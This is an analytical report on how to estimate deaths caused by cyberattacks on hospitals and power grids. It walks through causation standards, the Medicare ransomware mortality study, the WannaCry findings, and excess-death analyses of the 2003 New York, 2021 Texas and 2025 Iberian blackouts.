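Suppose a patient with a severe infection comes to hospital during an outage, gets a test result six hours late and dies. Doctors estimate that 30% of such patients die with a prompt result and 50% with a late one. The attack is not the sole cause, because the patient had an infection. To test for necessary cause, imagine 100 such patients. With late results 50 die instead of 30, so the delay accounts for 20 of the 50 deaths:

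(50 − 30) / 50 = 40%

The attributable fraction is the share of observed harm that would not have occurred without a given cause. It can serve as a rough estimate of the probability that a particular patient would have survived without the delay. At 40%, the delay probably was not a necessary cause of the death, but on most readings it was a contributing factor because it raised the risk substantially.

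If only 10% of patients died with a prompt result, the fraction would be 80%. That might be enough for a civil court that decides what probably happened, but not for a criminal court that requires near certainty.

The fraction exceeds one half only if the delay more than doubles the risk of death. No delay can do that for a patient who already had a 50% chance of dying, since the risk cannot exceed 100%. On group statistics alone, the deaths of the sickest patients can therefore never meet a "probably necessary" test, however badly the outage affected their care. Evidence about the individual, such as the obstetrician's texts at Springhill, can change the answer.

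| Case | Sole cause | Necessary cause | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springhill, if Kidd's account is right | No, because the cord and staff decisions also mattered | Yes, if a caesarean would have come in time | Yes |
| Düsseldorf, on Hartmann's conclusion | No | No | No |
| Synnovis, on the trust's finding | No | Undecided | Yes |

An assessor who required the attack to be the sole cause would count almost no indirect deaths, since the patient nearly always needed care for some other reason. Hartmann used the phrase "sole cause" for the woman's illness. Among the legal tests, California's "materially contribute" is closest to the contributing-factor standard, and the EU's draft guidance is closest to the necessary-cause standard.

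### Which patients are most exposed

Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, looked for patterns across many attacks and found that two groups of patients stood out. They identified 132 distinct harms to patients in 59 published studies from 13 countries, then added 184 posts from a search of 3,408 health forums on Reddit, for a total of 316.

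People in the first group have conditions such as stroke, cardiac arrest, sepsis and major trauma, in which minutes or hours decide the outcome. They come to harm when an ambulance has to go further, a scan or blood result comes late, or staff cannot reach a specialist because the paging system is down. The Düsseldorf patient was in this group. These deaths are easier to investigate because the delay and the death are close together in time and usually appear in the same few records.

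People in the second group depend on digital systems to stay stable and can decline quickly without them. A person with diabetes may lose the sensor readings that guide treatment at home, become dangerously ill, and arrive at a hospital that the same attack has disabled. Cancer patients are at risk because radiotherapy is given in a series of timed doses, and a gap gives tumour cells time to regrow. The review describes five patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. When chemotherapy software fails, doctors may have to reconstruct doses from memory.

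Harm to the second group can surface months later. In one Reddit post, a relative wrote that a patient's follow-up screening was cancelled, a recurrence of lung cancer was missed and the patient died shortly afterwards. An investigator would have to work out when the screening would have found the tumour and whether treatment could still have helped. Most such cases are probably never investigated.

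The total of 316 includes disruptions that the clinicians on the team judged to be a risk to patients, whether or not anyone was harmed. The team checked the Reddit posts for relevance but could hardly confirm what anonymous posters wrote. Straw and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies. Emergency care, surgery and cancer appear most often in the journals, while psychiatry, neurology and obstetrics feature more on Reddit. This difference may reflect who writes in each place as much as who is at risk.

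One death in the review fits neither direct nor second-order harm, so an assessor who uses only those two categories would miss it. A hacker stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. The attack had no physical effect, and the harm came from the exposure of private notes rather than the loss of a service.

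### Why confirmed deaths are an undercount

It is often hardest to prove that an outage caused a death among the patients most exposed to it, because their illness is already enough to explain the death. The outage also damages the evidence. Straw and colleagues point out that staff typically report adverse events through the hospital's computers, which the attack may have disabled. Some staff wrote on Reddit that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared for their jobs. After the 2021 attack in Ireland, health executives had no figures for specific harms, according to Claims Journal, although scores of patients had their treatment postponed.

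The Synnovis figures show how much more harm a longer search can find. Early reports recorded no serious harm, but by January 2025 doctors had recorded two cases of major harm, 11 of moderate harm and 120 of minor harm. Infosecurity Magazine later reported a total of 170 cases of harm among nearly 600 safety incidents linked to the attack. The death became public in June 2025. These numbers came from a review of hospitals, mental health trusts and primary care, and few attacks are reviewed so extensively.

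In Düsseldorf, the state government told parliament that prosecutors knew of no other medical complications that would widen their case. That is weak evidence that there were none, since the hospital could treat only about half its usual patients while its emergency department was closed. The government also said that it kept no statistics on attacks in the health sector, and that a full count would mean going through every cybercrime investigation by hand.

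Hospitals have reasons not to investigate too closely whether an attack caused a death. Teichmann explains that German hospitals can be liable for harm if they failed to organise adequate IT security, and that the Düsseldorf investigation also considered whether the hospital was partly to blame. The attackers had used a flaw in remote-access software, and a fix for it had been available since January. The hospital said it had installed the fix promptly, so the attackers may already have been inside its systems. Prosecutors held no employee liable, but another hospital's lawyers could reasonably take the case as a warning.

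Families who sue have to prove what caused the death, but the hospital holds most of the records. Rachel Rose, a lawyer whom McGee interviewed, suggested that other deaths may never have led to lawsuits because causation is so hard to prove in a negligence case. When a family sues, a confidential settlement can keep the evidence from the public.

### Blaming the attack for a death that would have happened anyway

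It is also easy to blame an attack for a death it did not cause. A week after the Düsseldorf attack, DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported a state ministry's suggestion that the delay had led to the woman's death. The New York Times called it the first known death from a cyberattack. Pressman, whose newsletter had carried the story, corrected it in November and noted that Microsoft had cited the death in a blog post only days earlier. In their introduction, written much later, Straw and colleagues cite news reports that delays from the attack caused the death, but do not mention that the prosecutor concluded otherwise.

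A patient's records can show that a test was late, but not whether the patient would have survived if it had been on time. Suppose 100 patients would normally die in a hospital each month, and an outage delays tests for half of all patients. Even if the delays were harmless, about 50 of the people who died would have a late test in their files. A reviewer who expected to find harm could write a convincing account of how the delay caused many of those deaths.

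Adding up individual cases can overcount or undercount the deaths an attack caused, depending on the standard reviewers use. In the earlier example of 300 late test results, the delay killed about 15 of the 45 patients who died. Reviewers who count every death to which the late result contributed could attribute all 45 to the attack, while reviewers who count only patients who would probably have survived without the delay will attribute none. An assessor can find the 15 only by comparing whole groups of patients.

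## Estimating deaths from attacks on hospitals

Researchers can detect a small added risk of death only by comparing large numbers of patients. If an attack adds 1.3 percentage points to every inpatient's risk of dying, a hospital with 35 inpatients should expect less than half an extra death, which nobody would notice. Across 5,000 inpatients in many hospitals, the same added risk means 65 extra deaths. If about 200 of the 5,000 would have died anyway, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 30, so an increase of 65 would stand out.

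*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) took this approach to ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) explains why it wasn't obvious beforehand that the attacks would increase deaths. Economists have found a good deal of overtreatment in American hospitals, so losing some tests and scans might do little harm. In one study, heart patients who came to hospital while senior cardiologists were away at conferences received less intensive treatment and were no more likely to die. But a study of nursing strikes found a large increase in deaths.

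### The attack records and the hospital bills

The team first built a database of attacks by combining data from HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats, with the breach reports that American healthcare organisations must file with the government. They then added news stories, press releases and breach notification letters, as they describe in Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*. The database contained 374 attacks on healthcare providers, including 74 on hospitals. Those 74 attacks hit 163 hospitals, because some struck several at once.

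*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) argues that the database probably misses few attacks on hospitals, because it would only miss those that appeared in neither the press nor the government's breach reports. That seems right for any attack serious enough that the hospital turned ambulances away, but the database could still miss a hospital that quietly paid the ransom and reported nothing.

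The researchers then linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals send Medicare a claim for each stay, which gives the dates, the diagnosis and whether the patient left alive. The researchers had every claim from the traditional "fee-for-service" part of the programme. These claims include deaths that nobody at the hospital suspected the attack had contributed to, which case investigations can miss.

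The study also uses comparison hospitals to estimate what would have happened without the attacks. The main control group consists of similar hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, which is a local market for specialist care. It excludes neighbouring hospitals because they take in diverted patients, so the attacks affect them too.

Attackers don't pick hospitals at random. In the published appendix, Neprash and colleagues report that only 6.8% of attacked hospitals were Critical Access Hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, compared with 20.4% of the matched controls. The attacked hospitals also had a higher death rate in 2019 (3.1% against 2.7%). The team therefore repeated the analysis with a second control group of hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later. These hospitals evidently attract attackers too, and differ mainly in when they were attacked.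 But most of the attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, which leaves fewer later victims to compare with and puts much of the data in the pandemic.

Both comparisons would be misleading if attackers tended to strike when a hospital was already struggling. The team checked whether ten characteristics of a hospital in the week before an attack, including its death rate and number of admissions, predicted when the attack came. None was a statistically significant predictor.

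### Why the study follows patients already in hospital

Ransomware attacks reduced the number of hospital patients by 17–24% in the first week, and numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). According to the draft, emergency departments received 26.2% fewer patients by ambulance in that first week, and revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44.1%.

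These changes make it unreliable to compare a hospital's death rates before and after an attack. If a hospital sends its sickest new patients elsewhere, its death rate may fall even as its care gets worse. The draft found some evidence that hospitals do this. Heart attacks, strokes and sepsis made up 14.8% of admissions before an attack and about 1.7 percentage points less in the first week.

The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack. The attack had not affected who was in this group, but these patients were sicker than average. Someone who stays for twenty days is much more likely to be in hospital on any given day than someone who stays for two, and long stays usually mean serious illness.

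The researchers dealt with this by using a method called difference-in-differences. They split everyone admitted in the five weeks before an attack into those who had already left when it began and those who were still there. They split patients at the control hospitals the same way, using the same date. Before any adjustment for patients' characteristics, the figures in the appendix work out as follows.

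- At the matched control hospitals, patients who were still there on the date died at a rate 2.77 points higher than those who had left. No attack had occurred, so this gap reflects how ill they were.
- At the attacked hospitals, the same gap was 3.95 points.
- The difference between the two gaps is 3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 points, which is the estimated effect of the attack.

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two groups of hospitals, including the higher death rate at the attacked ones. It relies on the assumption that, without the attack, the gap between the two kinds of patient would have been the same in both groups of hospitals.

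### How large the rise is, and how certain

Neprash and colleagues estimate that the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to the matched controls, after adjusting for age, sex, race, chronic illness, diagnosis, intensive care and other factors. That is a 34% increase relative to the sample's average death rate of 3.74%. With hospitals that were attacked later as the controls, the rise is 1.40 points on an average of 3.64%, or 38%.

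The published range of 34–38% therefore reflects only the choice of control group, and the statistical uncertainty is far larger. The standard errors of 0.44 and 0.45 percentage points give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. In relative terms, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 63%. These intervals are wide even though the smaller sample has 278,301 admissions, because patients caught in the same attack share its severity and the same hospital's response. This makes the effective sample size closer to 74 than to 278,301.

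The percentage increases also need care because they are relative to the average patient's risk of 3.74%. Patients already in hospital when the attack began were sicker than average, so their risk without the attack was higher. If it was 6%, for example, a rise of 1.27 percentage points would be a 21% increase. The figure in percentage points doesn't have this problem, so it is the better one for counting deaths.

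The estimate changes little under other versions of the analysis. Without patient characteristics in the model, it is 1.18 points with the matched controls and 1.36 with the later-attacked hospitals, close to the main results. Excluding the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, tests whether one unusual event was responsible. The estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but they become less precise, and the 95% interval with the matched controls just includes zero.

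If disruption caused the rise, more disruption should do more harm, and some of the draft's results fit that explanation. In the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the rise was 1.28 to 1.87 points, compared with 0.77 to 1.23 for all attacks in the draft. The draft also found a larger rise, of 2.20 to 2.27 points, among Black patients. According to Straw and colleagues, the published study found larger effects for patients in intensive care and for those with several illnesses.

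The draft also reports no increase in 30-day mortality, which includes deaths soon after a patient leaves hospital. This result is harder to reconcile with a large number of deaths, because if attacks kill patients who would otherwise have lived for years, 30-day mortality should rise too. The outage may have slowed discharges, so that some people died in hospital who would normally have died at home or in a hospice. Or the attack may have brought some deaths forward by days or weeks.

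The data may also have been too noisy to show the increase. With the main controls, the draft's 30-day estimate was a rise of 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.51, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 1.2. That range includes both zero and the 0.77-point rise that the draft found for deaths in hospital. The 30-day result is a good reason to treat the in-hospital figure with some caution, but it doesn't refute it.

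### From a rate to a number of deaths

The conversion is a single multiplication:

extra deaths = exposed patients × rise in the risk of death

According to the rounded figures in SecureWorld (2024), three in every 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die, and four in 100 die during an attack. That means about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed patients, those already in hospital when the attack began. The unrounded published estimates give 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000, with confidence intervals running from about 4 to 23.

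The 34% increase in mortality applies only to patients already in the hospital when the attack starts. The average attacked hospital might have about 35 such patients, so at 0.0127 additional deaths per patient, an attack would cause a little under half a death. Applying the increase to a full year of deaths gives a much higher, incorrect estimate. The average attacked hospital had 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019 and a death rate of 3.1%, or about 103 deaths, and 34% of 103 is 35 deaths per attack.

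The researchers first estimated 42 to 67 Medicare deaths over the six years, a figure the trade press repeated, for example in ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*. The published study's estimate is higher, cited by Straw and colleagues as 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month.

The published version estimates more deaths than the draft because it estimates a larger rise in risk. The number of exposed patients, found by dividing each death count by the matching rise in risk, hardly changed. In the draft, 42 deaths at 0.77 percentage points and 67 deaths at 1.23 points both imply about 5,450 exposed patients. In the published version, 69 deaths at 1.27 points and 76 deaths at 1.40 points both imply about 5,430.

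| Version and control hospitals | Rise in risk, in points (95% interval) | Relative rise | Medicare deaths, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, other hospitals in the state | 0.77 (−0.1 to 1.6) | 21% | 42 |
| Draft, hospitals attacked later | 1.23 (0.3 to 2.2) | 36% | 67 |
| Published, matched hospitals in the state | 1.27 (0.4 to 2.1) | 34% | 69 |
| Published, hospitals attacked later | 1.40 (0.5 to 2.3) | 38% | 76 |

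Most of the change is in the main comparison, where the estimate rose from 0.77 to 1.27 points. Only the higher estimate was significant at the 5% level. The draft compared attacked hospitals with every other general hospital in the state outside their region. The published version uses only those that resemble the attacked hospitals, which cuts the number of controls from about 1,900 to about 870. Closer matching is probably an improvement, and it brings the two methods nearer to each other. But the estimate grew by two-thirds when the controls changed, so it is less certain than a range of 69 to 76 suggests.

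Applying the confidence intervals to the same 5,430 patients gives a much wider range, from about 22 deaths to about 124. An assessor who needs one number could reasonably use 70, but should use the wider range in any later calculations.

Seventy deaths across 74 attacks is about one death per attack. Even with the 38% figure, only about 28% (0.38 / 1.38) of deaths among exposed patients are attributable to the attacks, and the fraction is lower if these patients' own risk was above average. Any one of the patients who died would therefore probably have died anyway.

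### Harm at neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital turns ambulances away, other hospitals have to take the patients. The best evidence on the effects comes from San Diego County, where ransomware disrupted a system of four hospitals for four weeks in May 2021. Those hospitals normally handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients.

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. They compared 6,114 visits in the four weeks before the attack with 7,039 during it and 6,704 in the four weeks after.

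During the attack, daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of people who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. For patients who needed a bed, the median time in the department rose from 614 to 822 minutes.

Confirmed strokes rose from 22 before the attack to 47 during it, then fell to 28 afterward. The hospitals still did brain scans about as quickly, with a median time from arrival to scan of 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths, so their study shows that the hospitals were strained but not whether anyone died as a result.

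*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers survival in the same neighbouring system over the same twelve weeks. Of 78 cardiac arrests, 44 began outside hospital. Among those 44, the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then recovered to about 42% afterwards.

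The numbers of patients behind these percentages are very small:

| Cardiac arrests that began outside hospital | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first period had only ten patients, so the 95% confidence interval around the 40% runs from about 12% to 74%. The fall in good outcomes was still statistically significant. The fall in survival, from 4 of 10 patients to 4 of 22, was not significant, but survival fell significantly when Pham and colleagues included the arrests that began in hospital.

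At face value, the harm is large, at about five extra deaths at two hospitals in a month. Four of the 22 patients survived, and about nine would have if the survival rate had been 40%. But the patients during the attack may have been less likely to survive anyway. Only 21% of all the arrests in that period started with a heart rhythm that can respond to an electric shock, compared with 33% before and 47% after, and patients with those rhythms are much more likely to survive. These differences could be due to chance, and so could part of the fall in survival. The study also lacked complete records of ambulance times and of whether a bystander had seen the collapse or given CPR.

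The whole county had 258 cardiac arrests outside hospital during the attack and 225 before it, which was not a significant increase. The extra patients at the two hospitals were probably people whom ambulances would normally have taken elsewhere. A study of whether the attack reduced survival overall would need to follow all 258 patients, including those who reached the county's other hospitals.

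The national study is more reassuring. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began. Their estimate for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.4). The draft also reported no increase among new patients at those hospitals.

These findings can both be true. The national figures average over dozens of attacks, many of them much milder than the one in San Diego, and over patients with every kind of illness. A large effect on a few cardiac arrest patients would barely change that average. The interval is also consistent with many deaths, because neighbouring hospitals have so many patients at any time. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would be far too small for the study to detect but would mean one more death per 1,000 patients. About a quarter of American hospital markets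 had an attacked hospital in the study period.

### Two findings on WannaCry

The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world on 12 May 2017. In England, it infected 34 NHS hospital trusts and disrupted another 46. Two studies of the trusts had seemingly contradictory results.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with the rest of April to June 2017. The infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions and 6% fewer emergency department visits a day, and about 13,500 outpatient appointments were cancelled. Deaths in emergency departments did not change significantly, with 310 across England that week, compared with 360 the week before and 303 the week after.

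The study's finding of no rise in deaths is weak evidence that nobody died because of WannaCry. It counted only deaths in the emergency department and excluded those on wards, where most hospital deaths occur. Emergency department deaths are rare, at about 0.3 per trust per day. Five of the infected trusts diverted ambulances, so some patients who died after a longer journey would have died at another trust. The infected departments also had fewer visits, so their deaths could have stayed level even if each patient's risk had gone up.

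The comparison was also imprecise. The estimated difference between infected and other trusts was zero deaths a day, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.1. At the top of that interval, 34 trusts would have had about 24 extra deaths over seven days, roughly a third of the American total for six years. WannaCry was a much shorter emergency than a typical ransomware attack on a hospital, because a researcher had found a way to stop the software spreading by the evening of the first day. The paper itself calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

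Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, studied whether hospitals do better when they can see family doctors' records, and included exposure to WannaCry as one of many background factors. In 2017, trusts that the attack had affected scored 7.3 points higher (95% interval 3.4 to 11.1) on a standard mortality index, which covers deaths in hospital or within 30 days of leaving, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

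| | Ghafur and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths included | In the emergency department | In hospital or within 30 days of discharge |
| Period | One week, against the surrounding three months | One year |
| Hospitals | NHS hospital trusts across England, 34 of them infected | About 135 general hospital trusts |
| Result for affected trusts | No significant change | 7.3 points higher on the index |

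Zhang and colleagues' index is much better at picking up deaths on the wards and after discharge. But it covers a whole year, while the worst of the disruption lasted about a week. On such an index, 100 normally stands for the expected number of deaths, so 7.3 points is about 7% more deaths over the year, or nearly four weeks' worth. For the attack week alone to account for this, deaths that week would have had to reach almost five times their normal level, which someone would surely have noticed.

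The disruption could have had lasting effects through cancelled appointments and late diagnoses, but it is more likely that the affected trusts were already different before the attack. WannaCry infected computers that lacked a Microsoft update, and a trust that had fallen behind on its software may also have been short of money or staff. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for staffing, bed occupancy and digital maturity, but they do not claim that the attack caused the difference, and they say it needs further investigation. Checking whether the same trusts already scored higher in 2016 would be a useful first step.

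Neither study gives a usable estimate of deaths. Ghafur and colleagues' result is compatible with no deaths or with about two dozen, and Zhang and colleagues' figure is too large to be the effect of one week of disruption. The American study is a better basis for an estimate because it follows ward patients, covers many attacks and compares the same hospitals before and after an attack.

### Deaths missing from the American count

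The estimate of 69 to 76 deaths covers a narrow group of patients, and most of what it omits would probably raise the total. It still isn't a strict minimum, because the confidence interval is wide and the draft's 30-day result doesn't rule out that some of these patients would have died within weeks even without an attack.

The count would exclude the death of Nicko Silar, the baby in the Springhill lawsuit, even if the attack caused it. She was too young for Medicare, her mother arrived a week after the attack began, and Nicko died nine months later.

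The data exclude children, most adults under 65, and older people whose Medicare cover comes through a private plan. Younger patients are less likely to die in hospital, so applying the 1.27-point rise to all hospital patients would probably overstate the deaths. But leaving younger patients out treats their deaths as zero.

For patients admitted in the first week of an attack, the draft estimated that mortality rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. It treats this figure as less reliable because hospitals were choosing which patients to accept. The average attacked hospital admits about 64 Medicare patients in a normal week, or about 51 if admissions fall by a fifth. Across the 148 attacked hospitals in the published comparison, that makes about 7,600 patients. The estimated rise in mortality would then mean roughly 33 to 41 more deaths, increasing the total by about half.

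Claims data cannot show what happened to people who never reached a hospital, such as those who stayed home with chest pain after hearing that the hospital was closed, or who died in an ambulance on a longer journey. Some of the 360 people who left the San Diego emergency departments without being seen may also have been harmed. In the draft, nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the emergency visits that attacked hospitals lost, so fairly few people may have gone without any care.

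A cancer scan missed during an attack might shorten a patient's life by years, but the death would not appear in any figure for the month of the attack. The clean-up may also cause harm. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about 10% of which had suffered a data breach. Death rates among heart patients rose in the months and years after a breach, and the researchers suggested that new security measures had slowed staff down. But the study covered breaches of all kinds, including some as minor as a lost laptop, so it provides little evidence about outages.

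**Attacks on other providers.** Only 74 of the 374 attacks in the database hit hospitals. The other 300 hit clinics and other providers, and the count includes their patients only if they were also in an attacked hospital. An attack like the one on Synnovis could disrupt several American hospitals without adding to the count.

About 26% of attacked hospitals were rural, compared with 49% of hospitals that weren't attacked, so the average mostly reflects towns and cities with other hospitals nearby. Straw and colleagues cite a separate finding by Neprash's team that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for attacked hospitals in rural areas. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

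The count covers only the United States and stops at the end of 2021. Straw and colleagues could not combine the studies in their international review into one estimate, because some measured survival, some counted cancelled appointments and most were qualitative. An assessor who applies the American figures to a hospital in Ireland or India has to assume that its patients are about as ill as American patients, that its staff depend as heavily on computers, and that another hospital is as easy to reach.

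## Estimating deaths from failures of power and water

Researchers could study hospitals because attackers had hit 163 of them, but there is no comparable set of attacks on power grids. UC Santa Cruz (2024) described malware attacks in Ukraine as the only cyberattacks on a power grid up to that point, and they caused local blackouts that lasted hours. In the 2015 attack, more than 200,000 people lost power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which is about 50,000 person-days if "several" means six. At the rates worked out below, an outage that size would cause less than one death, which nobody could detect in a population where several people die every day anyway.

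To estimate deaths from cyberattacks on the grid, analysts use death rates from blackouts with other causes, mainly accidents and storms. This is partly reasonable, because someone on an oxygen machine is in the same danger whatever caused the outage. But the cause can affect how long the outage lasts and what else goes wrong. A hurricane also floods homes and blocks roads. A cyberattack might not block roads, but the attacker could time it for the coldest week of the year.

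### The New York blackout of 2003

The most useful case is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which stretched from New York City to Ontario. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, it reached the city at about 4:10 pm, on a day with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening.

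Officials reported six deaths, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning, as Lumley (2012) recounts in *Counting deaths from power outages*. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, took a different approach. They used the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died on the blackout days anyway. In simplified form, their regression is

log(expected deaths) = usual level + weekday + weather + season and long-term trend + b × blackout

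The blackout variable is 1 on the days of the blackout and 0 on every other day, so b measures the change in deaths on blackout days that is not accounted for by the other terms. Because the model uses logarithms, b can be converted to a percentage change. For example, a b of about 0.22 corresponds to a 25% rise in deaths.

The model needs controls because deaths vary for many other reasons. Heat kills people even when the power is on, and the weather term removes those deaths. It keeps the deaths that occurred because air conditioners had stopped, since the blackout caused them. The seasonal term is needed because fewer people die in August than in winter, so comparing August deaths with the yearly average would understate the rise. The model also allows for overdispersion, which means that daily deaths vary more than a simple model of random events would predict. Otherwise, the confidence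 intervals would be too narrow.

Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and all other deaths, mostly from disease, by 25% (12% to 41%). Total deaths rose by 28%, or about 90 excess deaths. Because few people die in accidents on a normal day, these percentages imply that only about 10 of the 90 were accidental. The official count had missed nearly all of the other 80 or so.

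The regression cannot show how those people died. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists several explanations that Anderson and Bell suggested: frail people climbing stairs because the lifts had stopped, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies, heat and air pollution. People aged 65 to 74 were most at risk. Some people may also have died because their electrical medical equipment lost power. The NYC Health Department found that 7.6% of the city's households, and nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, include someone who uses such equipment.

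If the blackout had only hastened deaths by a few days, the number of deaths should have dipped afterwards. Anderson and Bell found no dip, and the risk of dying stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. The main weakness of their study is that it covers a single event, so b would also include the effect of anything else unusual about those two days.

### Official counts and excess deaths

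A more recent blackout shows the same gap between official and statistical death counts, though the evidence is much weaker. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Fumes or fires caused four of the eight deaths, as people improvised light, heat or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained three models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, divided by age, sex and region. They used the model that best reproduced the daily figures to predict how many people would have died in the week of the blackout if the power had stayed on. On the day of the blackout and the next two days, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (95% interval 28 to 300), a rise of 2.4%. Portugal had six more (interval −65 to 73), so the blackout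 had no clear effect there.

Almost none of Spain's excess deaths occurred on the day itself. Over the full week, the estimated excess shrank to 72 deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died a few days early, which would produce a spike and then a dip. But adding four mostly normal days also adds noise, which alone could hide a real effect. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and they imply very different amounts of lost life.

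García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's routine monitoring system and estimated a similar total of 147 excess deaths over three days. Their interval, from −35 to 330, includes zero. They also compared that excess with the excess in every other three-day window at the same time of year in six separate years. It ranked twelfth of 162, so roughly one window in 14 had an excess at least as large, nearly all of them without a blackout. García-García and colleagues found the clearest rise among people aged 65 to 84, whereas Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over.

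The 2021 winter storm in Texas was far colder, and the outage lasted longer. Yu, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *A valuation framework for customers impacted by extreme temperature-related outages* that more than 4.5 million homes lost power, and they cite an analysis that links nearly 200 deaths to the blackout. Hypothermia and frostbite accounted for 65% of deaths, and some people froze inside their homes.

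| Blackout | Weather | Deaths linked to the blackout | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | Hot | 6 | About 90 |
| Texas, 2021 | Severe cold | Nearly 200 | – |
| Spain, 2025 | Mild | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) |
| Portugal, 2025 | Mild | 1 | 6 (−65 to 73) |

The Texas figure should be compared with New York's six deaths, not its 90. At about 2.7 people per home, some 12 million Texans lost power. If they were without it for one to three days on average, there were roughly 6 to 17 linked deaths per million person-days without power. New York's six deaths amount to less than one per million. By this measure, the Texas outage was at least seven times as deadly.

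Multiplying the Texas deaths by 15, the ratio of 90 to 6, would be a mistake, because counts of linked deaths probably miss a smaller share of the deaths from an outage in severe cold. A doctor can recognise hypothermia in someone found in a freezing house, but a heart attack on a dark staircase looks like any other heart attack. The problem with an excess-death estimate for Texas is that it has to separate deaths caused by the outage from deaths the cold would have caused anyway, since cold also kills people whose heating works.

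Deaths from a power outage are easy to confuse with deaths from the heat wave in which it occurs. Yu and colleagues attribute at least 600 excess deaths to grid failures during the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, but those failures affected only tens of thousands of customers. An outage that small might account for a handful of deaths, so the heat must have caused nearly all the rest.

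### Scaling by person-days

To get from past blackouts to a hypothetical attack, analysts usually assume that deaths rise in a straight line with the number of people affected and the time they spend without power:

deaths = people without power × days × deaths per person-day

A July 2015 working draft of the American government's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* uses this method. The draft covers physical attacks on the grid, but the arithmetic would be the same for a cyberattack. Its high estimate is based on a one-day blackout like the one in 2003, with 90 deaths and 400 injuries and illnesses. Its best estimate is based on a three-hour daytime outage in a metropolitan area of 2,138,460 people, or about 267,000 person-days. The draft scales the high figures down in proportion to get zero deaths and two injuries or illnesses.

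Those results show a problem with the denominator. The draft must have used something like 50 million person-days for the high case to reduce 400 injuries to two and 90 deaths to zero. That is roughly everyone affected by the 2003 blackout for one day, and it implies fewer than two deaths per million person-days. But the 90 deaths all occurred in New York City, which had about 8 million people, so the calculation in effect assumes that nobody died anywhere else.

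Using only the city's population gives a higher rate. The study covers two calendar days, so the denominator could be anywhere from 8 million to 16 million person-days:

- 90 deaths over 16 million person-days is about 6 per million.
- 90 deaths over 8 million person-days is about 11 per million.

At these rates, the draft's three-hour outage would cause two or three deaths instead of none. The draft warns that the figure of 90 is "likely to be inflated" by the city's density. That may well be true for a suburb where few people need a lift, but it doesn't justify assuming no deaths there.

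If an attack left 100 million people without power for a week, that would be 700 million person-days. At 6 to 11 deaths per million person-days, the outage would cause about 4,000 to 8,000 deaths. In a normal week, about 17,000 of every 100 million Americans die, so deaths would rise by between a quarter and a half. This example illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

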